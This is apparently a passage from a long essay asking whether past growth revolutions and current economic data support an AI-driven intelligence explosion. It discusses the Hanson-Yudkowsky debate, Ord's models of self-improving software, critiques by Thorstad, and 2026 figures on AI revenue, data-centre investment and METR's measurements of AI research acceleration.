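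Our failure to detect other civilisations counts most strongly against the combined claim that they are common, expand for a long time and are easy to see, but it does not show which part of that claim is false. A civilisation could go through several ever-faster revolutions and then level off without our noticing. Three of the ten scenarios for Earth's future have extensive technology but an atmosphere that telescopes could not distinguish from Earth's before farming began.

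Telescopes may soon provide better evidence about the early stages. Mills and colleagues expect planets with oxygen-rich air to be fairly common if there are no hard steps, and rare if oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step. Nitrogen dioxide, which forms when fuel burns, could be a sign of industry. But astronomers would need to measure another civilisation on at least three dates to learn whether its growth was speeding up.

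## Does the pattern support an intelligence explosion?

Nobody can yet measure growth on other planets, so the historical pattern is mainly useful for forecasting growth on Earth. There are two arguments that AI will make growth much faster. The first is an extrapolation that growth will probably jump again because it has jumped before, and that AI is a likely cause. The second relies on a mechanism, Kremer's loop between population and ideas, which weakened when richer people began to have fewer children. If AI systems can do research, an economy can again turn output into researchers by building computers.

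Predicting another jump in growth by extrapolation requires a series of past jumps, but not an explanation of them. An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, could happen even if growth had never jumped before, so the case for that mechanism requires evidence about AI research.

### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts over which kind of reasoning to trust. The posts became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly. According to Hanson's summary, they agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that historical trends were only suggestive.

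Hanson relied on the growth record. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum earlier that year, he had proposed human-level machine intelligence as a trigger for the next speed-up. He argued in the debate that human brains, farming and industry could be grouped together because the concepts he used to compare them came from economists who had tested those concepts for decades. He estimated a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

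Yudkowsky objected that a trend can break when its cause changes. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at human speed. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the work, chips should improve faster, however steady the trend had been. He accepted that this kind of reasoning could show that progress should speed up, but not by how much.

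Yudkowsky also pointed to the first molecule that copied itself. Nobody could have predicted living things by extrapolating trends from the billions of years before it. He admitted, though, that he might not have foreseen them either, so the example shows that extrapolation can fail, but not that reasoning about causes would have done better.

Hanson's counterexample was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. By 1968 his group could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became unusually productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky thought the feedback in Engelbart's case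 was too weak for a fair comparison. This is a reasonable reply, since a better mouse helps engineers work without making them more capable engineers. The argument therefore depends on how strong the feedback is, which neither of them had measured.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly predicting different things. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up, while Yudkowsky thought a single AI might go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson considered that less than 1% likely. His growth series is compatible with either outcome, because a world economy can double quickly whether one AI or a million companies drive the growth.

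In a later post, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky called disputes over which past cases count as similar "reference class tennis". One commenter had grouped the intelligence explosion with predictions of a new world, good or evil, and claimed that none had ever come true. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry, which did happen. Extrapolation alone gives no way to choose between these groups, and choosing the one whose cases have similar causes already requires some theory of the mechanism.

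### From Good's argument to an equation

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described what he called an "intelligence explosion". If a machine far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

The argument leaves out how large each improvement is. If the first machine improves on its predecessor by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, the improvements never end, but their combined gain stays below 22%. An explosion requires the gains to stay large as easy improvements run out.

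Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the condition mathematically. He starts from Jones's growth model and lets A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research the same computers can do:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, so that twice as many researchers may achieve less than twice as much. A larger β means that further improvements get harder to find more quickly. If AI does all the research, then L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing power. Substituting this and holding C fixed gives:

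rate of change of A = constant × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

This has the same form as the hyperbolic equation that Roodman fitted to world output, with B equal to λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, because additional researchers then speed up progress more than the rising difficulty of the work slows it.

The table compares three cases in which efficiency takes a year to double for the first time.

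| λ | β | r | Eleventh doubling | Time for 17 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 6.5 weeks | 5.2 years |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 year | 17 years |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 8 years | 144 years |

When r is 1.3, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling raises the growth rate by 23% (a factor of 2^0.3), so the next takes 81% as long, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 5.3 years. When r is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, so growth is slower than exponential even though AI is still improving itself. Fairly small differences in λ and β therefore determine whether progress explodes or slows for more than a century.

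Ord points out that this is a model of efficiency rather than intelligence. It describes more and more researchers running on the same computers, but leaves out the possibility that they also become cleverer, which could make growth faster. It also has no separate term for the computing power that experiments use. If better software doesn't reduce the computing power each experiment needs, growth could be slower.

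### The length of each round

In these equations, every improvement takes effect instantly. In practice, someone has to design, train and start using a new system before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the length of each round the "generation time", and finds that it determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

For example, suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² a year. If improvements take effect continuously, A becomes infinite after one year. If each round of improvement takes a year and adds A² at the end, A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and about 3.3 million after five. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date.

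Ord proves that growth in rounds has a vertical asymptote only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and their gains add up without limit. Rounds that last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on fit into two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also get shorter, but their total length has no limit, so A never reaches infinity at a finite date, no matter how much each round adds. If the rounds shorten fast enough, adding the same fixed amount in each one is enough to produce an asymptote.

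In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in which computer speeds double in two years and AI then takes over the research. Running twice as fast, the AI researchers achieve the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, until computer speed becomes infinite after four years. But building a chip factory takes time however fast its designers think. Ord considers it very unlikely that any important loop can have a generation time arbitrarily close to zero.

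A minimum round length greatly changes the outcome. Suppose the first round takes six months, each later one is 10% shorter, and every round doubles efficiency. Without a minimum, A reaches infinity after 60 months. If no round can take less than a month, the first 17 rounds still take 50 months, but after that growth is only exponential, with efficiency doubling once a month.

Growth can therefore be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. The usual equation, with A raised to a fixed power, cannot produce such growth. Some other continuous equations can, such as one in which A grows in proportion to A × log A, but Ord finds that this kind of growth becomes the normal case once rounds take time.

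Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through four phases. Progress would start at a steady rate set by human researchers, accelerate as AI shortens each round of improvement, settle at a much faster steady rate when the rounds cannot get any shorter, and finally level off. The first three phases resemble one of Hanson's steps, in which exponential growth gives way, after a short transition, to faster exponential growth. But Ord derives the pattern from limits on how quickly AI can improve AI, without reference to farming or industry.

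His analysis also makes it harder to recognise an explosion from data. Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would increase about 310-fold in a year but would have no asymptote, though many people would see a hyperbola in the first three months. No finite run of measurements can show whether an asymptote lies ahead, because that depends on later growth. Change can be very fast without an asymptote, however. If AI permanently made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

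### Is software research productive enough?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen. He argues that researchers make the easiest discoveries first, much as people fishing in a pond catch the easiest fish first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

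Thorstad is right that AI cannot abolish this difficulty, but models of the intelligence explosion already include it. In Ord's equation it is β, and the question is whether β is larger than λ. Thorstad himself notes that Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 review for Open Philanthropy, builds falling research productivity into its model. Davidson considered the whole economy, where AI could also help build more computers. C would then grow along with A, making acceleration easier than with fixed computing power. Fisher and Severini list the review among economic studies that conclude AI may transform productivity in the coming decades, especially if it becomes as generally capable as people.

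For software alone, the best evidence comes from past improvements in efficiency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues for several kinds of software. These suggest that doubling research effort generally more than doubles efficiency. In Ord's equation, doubling the effort eventually multiplies efficiency by 2^(λ/β), which is more than 2 only if λ exceeds β. This factor is about 3 in the first row of the table and about 1.5 in the last.

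MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless give only a roughly even chance that AI doing software research would make progress accelerate. This caution seems right, because the estimates describe human researchers who had growing amounts of computing power for their experiments, whereas the software loop has to work with fixed computing power. The returns would also have to be much better than those for productivity across the whole economy, where MacAskill and Moorhouse use a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, which would make r about −0.65. Software efficiency and economic productivity are different quantities, so software could well have better returns, but we can't assume that it does.

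If the loop does accelerate, software may still have much room to improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI systems need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does, and think software could eventually become more efficient than the brain. Matching the brain's efficiency would take about 17 doublings, the number in the last column of the table.

### A century of progress in a decade

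In their main forecast, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do, the following decade will more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress. Progress would have to be ten times as fast as now, which they calculate requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. The forecast does not depend on the software loop accelerating.

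To make progress ten times as fast for ten years, effort has to rise to a little over 600 times its starting level. With λ at 0.75, some of the added work is duplicated, so the initial speed-up takes 21.5 times as much effort rather than ten. Ideas then also get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to keep growing by 40% a year instead of the usual 4% to maintain that pace. Over ten years, this growth multiplies effort by another 29.

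They expect effort to grow far more than this. In their cautious scenario, AI companies can no longer scale up the training of new models and the software loop doesn't accelerate, but AI research effort still grows fivefold each year. That is about ten-million-fold in a decade, enough in their model for more than 300 years of progress. By their 2025 figures, the actual rate was at least 25-fold a year, because each year running a model of given ability became ten times cheaper and the computing power available to run models grew 2.5-fold.

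They describe this as 600 times faster than the growth in human research effort, a figure that compares annual percentages (2,400% with 4%). Measured in doublings per year, it is about 80 times faster. That gap is still so large that even a big error in the growth rate would not invalidate the argument, but mistaken assumptions about how research works could be much more serious.

### Work that stays slow

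The slowest parts of a process limit how fast the whole can go. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which nine-tenths of a procedure becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before. The whole procedure is then only ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century's progress in a decade requires exactly that increase. If more than a tenth of research time goes on work that AI cannot speed up, such as drug trials in people, the forecast fails no matter how many AI researchers there are.

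MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that not every field has to speed up. Mathematics and computer science could advance enormously even if progress in medicine is still limited by the time clinical trials take. AI could also put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into choosing the best experiments, replace some experiments with simulations, and get more out of old data. People, and later robots, could run many more experiments at the same time.

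The first part of this reply is weaker than it looks because a sector that improves very quickly can shrink as a share of the economy, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a footnote. Farming became so productive that it now makes up less than 1% of American output, so further gains there do little to raise average productivity. Similarly, even if mathematics advanced rapidly, slower progress elsewhere could limit economic growth.

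They also estimate how much difference physical limits would make. In this version, research effort depends on thinking (weight 0.7) and on physical labour and equipment (weight 0.3). If the physical part does not grow, their numbers imply that thinking has to increase about 7,000-fold over the decade instead of 600-fold. Their cautious scenario easily provides that. But the formula assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments, and the objection is that it cannot.

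A different formula gives much less acceleration. If AI researchers do the easily divided work first, adding more of them helps less and less. In one such model, which MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to the economist Phil Trammell, the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Increasing effort ten-million-fold then makes progress just 13 times faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that in this model the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear". The forecast therefore depends much more on how well thinking can replace experiments than on how many AI researchers there will be.

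Robots could loosen the physical limit too. If automated factories could build copies of themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them were doing so at any one time, the number of factories would double about every two and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think much faster growth may eventually be possible, because fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. That shows that physics does not rule out Hanson's two-week doubling, but robots would also have to mine ore and build chip factories.

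### How extraordinary is the claim?

Thorstad argues more broadly that the claim that AI will keep accelerating until it is vastly more intelligent than people is unusual and needs unusually strong evidence. He separates it from weaker economic claims, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. Much of his case could therefore be right even if AI brings a century of progress in a decade.

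Because growth has sped up greatly before, another speed-up should be less surprising. But the Industrial Revolution took generations even in Britain, so it does little to show that such a change could happen within months.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Computing power for chess and Go has grown exponentially, while Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, have risen only linearly. But as Ord explains, the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Neither Elo ratings nor odds measure how much better a system has become at research, so this evidence supports neither side.

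His criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom is more convincing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom obtained hyperbolic growth by supposing that AI systems doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort spent on improving them stayed the same. He called this roughly in line with past progress in chips and software. But progress in chips required the 18-fold increase in researchers that Bloom and colleagues reported, which is evidence that improvements were getting harder. This defeats Bostrom's argument from past trends, but not an argument that includes an estimate of the increasing difficulty.

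### What remains without the historical pattern

Fisher and Severini hold that people who disagree about AI's future are mostly disagreeing about how to read history. They identify three questions behind the dispute: whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how long a period we should use for predictions, and whether new ideas will outpace the obstacles to further progress. They think science cannot prove an answer to any of them.

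They are largely right about extrapolation, because Hanson's forecast depends on which events count as transitions. Surveys of experts do not avoid the problem if the experts already share a view of history. Fisher and Severini note that about 68% of the respondents to the surveys Bostrom used came from conferences that the pollsters had organised.

They are less persuasive about the mechanism. Researchers can measure how much software improves when more people work on it, how long each round of improvement takes, and how much research time goes on physical experiments. These measurements are difficult, and Ord's result means they could never prove that an asymptote lies ahead, but they could show whether AI research is speeding up and what is holding it back.

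Most of the case for an intelligence explosion would remain without the pattern of past revolutions, because Good's argument, Ord's equations and the estimates of returns to software research don't rely on it. We would lose the basis for Hanson's two-week doubling time and for his estimate that a new growth mode should arrive within about a century. We would also have less reason to expect something else to speed up growth if AI didn't.

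Kremer's theory would still be relevant, since it describes the same kind of feedback loop and does not depend on growth having come in steps. Two centuries of fairly steady growth in the richest countries are only weak evidence against the mechanism, because for much of that time extra output no longer produced extra researchers. Even without the historical pattern, there is a serious case that AI could make technological progress several times faster, and perhaps a 50% chance that AI software research would speed itself up for a time.

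## Is a faster growth mode visible in today's economy?

In Hanson's model, a new growth mode starts as a small, fast-growing sector, so it should be visible before it transforms the whole economy. Anyone who thinks AI is starting a new mode can look for that sector now.

### A small sector that grows fast

Suppose a sector makes up 1% of output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by each part's share of output:

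total growth = share × 100% + (1 − share) × 3%

| Years from the start | Sector's share of output | Total growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.14% | 3.1% |
| 0 | 1% | 4% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% |
| 5 | 22% | 24% |
| 7 | 51% | 53% |

Three years before the start, the sector adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to growth, too little for anyone to notice. Eight years later, the whole economy is growing by 24% a year. Normal growth today is therefore weak evidence against a new mode.

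A small, fast-growing sector isn't strong evidence for a new growth mode either. Hanson warns that fast-growing processes almost always slow down once the size of the total economy starts to limit them. He gives science as an exception. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from around 1750, when world output took about a century to double, and world output eventually reached the same pace. But Hanson already knew the industrial doubling time when he looked for a match. He also lists the number of important discoveries, which doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers, which doubled every 10, so nobody in 1750 could have known which series to follow.

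Computing shows that one sector can grow quickly without speeding up the whole economy. Hanson noted in 2000 that computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades, yet the world economy has not sped up since. Computing became so much cheaper that its share of spending stayed modest even as its quantity grew rapidly. A sector has to grow in value as well as in quantity to raise total growth in the way the table shows.

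### How large is the AI sector?

AI revenue is growing fast enough to pass the first part of the test. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The two companies' combined revenue grew more than fivefold in a year.

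At that quarterly rate, the two companies earn about $108 billion a year, roughly 0.3% of US GDP and less than 0.15% of world output. The figure leaves out other AI developers, such as Google, but it also overstates what the two companies add to the economy, because much of the money goes straight to their suppliers of computing power.

Growth has slowed recently. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. A few months is too short a period to show that the sector is levelling off, and revenue that grows 47% a quarter still doubles every five and a half months.

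The two companies could grow much more slowly than that and still raise the economy's total growth rate within a few years. If their revenue doubled each year from 0.3% of US GDP, and the rest of the economy grew by 3% a year, total growth would reach about 4% in two years, 7% in four and 11% in five.

Computing capacity has grown quickly for longer. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. That figure covers the largest individual projects, not the world's total capacity. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles about every nine months.

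*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. That is almost eight times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, though data centres are also used for other work. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Much of the expansion therefore depends on money from investors and from technology companies' older businesses.

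This makes Hanson's warning about limits especially relevant. If spending on data centres doubled every year, it would overtake all other private investment in the United States, now 16.1% of GDP, within about three years. Outside investors could not pay for many more doublings after that, so revenue from AI would have to fund them.

Forecasts for the buildout are more modest. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of $10.3 trillion in investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year. That would be a larger share of the economy than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms reached. But it is only about one and a half times the current share, so the projection is of a very large investment boom that levels off.

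### What has AI done to total output?

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the data-centre buildout had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Data-centre spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of the extra money went on imports, which do not count towards US GDP. The accompanying stock-market boom made shareholders richer and encouraged spending, which brought the total effect to 0.6%. These gains accumulated from mid-2024, so the total boost to annual growth was only about a quarter of a percentage point.

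The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that economists credited AI spending with 39% or even 92% of American growth in 2025. Several banks later put the contribution of AI spending close to zero, mainly because they subtracted imported equipment.

Imports matter less for Hanson's model because it covers the whole world economy. A chip made in Asia for an American data centre adds nothing to US GDP but does add to world output. But the above-trend American spending is less than 0.6% of world output. Some of this spending also replaced other investment. Furman finds that American non-residential construction, excluding data centres and power, fell by 13% in a year, and higher interest rates are one likely reason.

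All of these figures describe the effect of buying equipment, which any investment boom would have. A new growth mode also requires AI to make the economy more productive. Furman thinks a small gain has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also finds small effects so far and attributes most of the recent rise in productivity growth to causes that came before generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

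Others see a bigger change. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that productivity is on a J-curve. Firms first spend time and money learning to use a new technology, which holds productivity down, and then start to benefit. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* disputes this. Measured productivity grew by roughly 2.5%, but adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment eliminates the apparent technology boom.

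The sceptics have the better case on present evidence, but we would expect a delay even if faster growth were coming. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes a usual order for technologies with many uses. Capability improves and costs fall, then firms invest and adopt the technology, and only later does national productivity rise. On that account, weak productivity figures in 2026 are little guide to productivity in 2031, and earlier signs would appear in capability.

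### Can AI do the research that improves AI?

Progress is fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured "time horizons" for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software.

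The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, a bias the reanalysis could not test for.

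METR also tried tasks that require judgement, with worse results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Real work is also harder than the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The tasks that agents complete half the time at OpenAI are therefore only a few hours long. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such workplace data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do by a large and growing margin.

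Naam is right about the level, but OpenAI's figures show rapid improvement. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at the March success rate more than doubled in seven months.

An AI researcher also has to decide which experiments to run. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill separately from programming. In eight open-ended problems, a model or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer ran every experiment. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best expert attempt at each problem.

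The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that, unlike much research, give quick, clear feedback.

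Inventing a new method is harder still. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which models tried to match a recent human invention they had not seen, a training technique that lets an AI system learn from its own earlier mistakes. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. The test covered only one invention, so the exact percentage matters little, but the models were clearly far from replacing the researchers who invented the technique.

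AI can speed up research even while people direct it. METR spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and rules out faster growth in training computation as the cause.

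Staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were accurate and AI sped up only half of the work, the whole process would be about 1.8 times as fast, close to the measured figure. But the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and concerns a newer model than the one used for most of the year's work. Outsiders also cannot properly check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

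This is the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. It does not show that each speed-up will produce a larger one, which an intelligence explosion requires.

### Why growth forecasts differ so much

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest forecasts of AI's effect on productivity in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that firms could profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade.

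In a review for Open Philanthropy, Davidson considered whether the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year, which would double it in under three years. This could happen if AI and robots replaced people in nearly all work, because extra output would again produce extra workers.

| Forecast or scenario | Growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.07 percentage points a year of extra productivity growth | AI takes over about one task in twenty |
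| Other low estimates, cited by O'Neill and colleagues | GDP a few per cent higher after a decade | Firms adopt AI slowly, and demand limits the gains |
| Ye and colleagues | Income per person grows 4.1% a year in 2100 | AI has the effect of an earlier industrial revolution |
| Davidson | World output grows more than 30% a year | AI replaces nearly all human labour |
| Hanson | World output doubles about every two weeks | The next speed-up is as large as the past ones |

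O'Neill and colleagues explain the gap by noting that AI researchers usually expect machines to match people at almost all intellectual work, while most economists do not. The low forecasts are also based only on models such as GPT-4, from 2023. Acemoglu's share of tasks now looks too small to describe what AI could do, because models can complete much longer tasks than they could in 2023. It may still be a reasonable guide to what firms will do in the next few years, because so many of them hardly use AI. For the 30% forecast to come true, much more than better software is needed, because robots would have to take over most building, repair, cooking and care work.

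### How to tell a new mode from a boom

The clearest sign of a faster growth mode would be AI revenue that keeps doubling at least once a year as it becomes a large part of the economy. In an ordinary boom, growth slows as the best customers sign up and competitors cut prices. If AI revenue passed 4% or 5% of US GDP around 2030 and was still doubling every year, that would be hard to explain as an ordinary boom. If it levelled off at 1% or 2%, AI could still be a very valuable industry, but it would have failed Hanson's test.

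A new growth mode should also generate enough income to fund its own expansion, so it should keep growing even if investors lose enthusiasm. Furman estimates that if the buildout stopped and AI companies' stock-market gains disappeared, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year. A fall in share prices alone would not rule out a new mode, since railways and the internet both kept spreading after investors lost fortunes on them. But if AI companies could not expand without outside money, their rapid growth would have to end.

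Total output would show later, but more decisively, whether a faster growth mode has begun. The fastest doubling of the world economy took about 15 years, or roughly 4.7% growth a year. Several years of growth above 6% that did not follow a recession would be unprecedented. Productivity would also have to rise in industries that use AI but don't produce it, after adjusting for how intensively firms use their staff and equipment. Growth of 3% or 4% would not be enough evidence, because an investment boom or an ordinary useful technology could produce it.

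Research tests could give an earlier warning. If models repeatedly matched new human inventions they had not seen, and the quality of their results on tests like TasteVal began to double faster, the feedback loop would be getting stronger. This would only count if people no longer chose the problems or corrected the mistakes.
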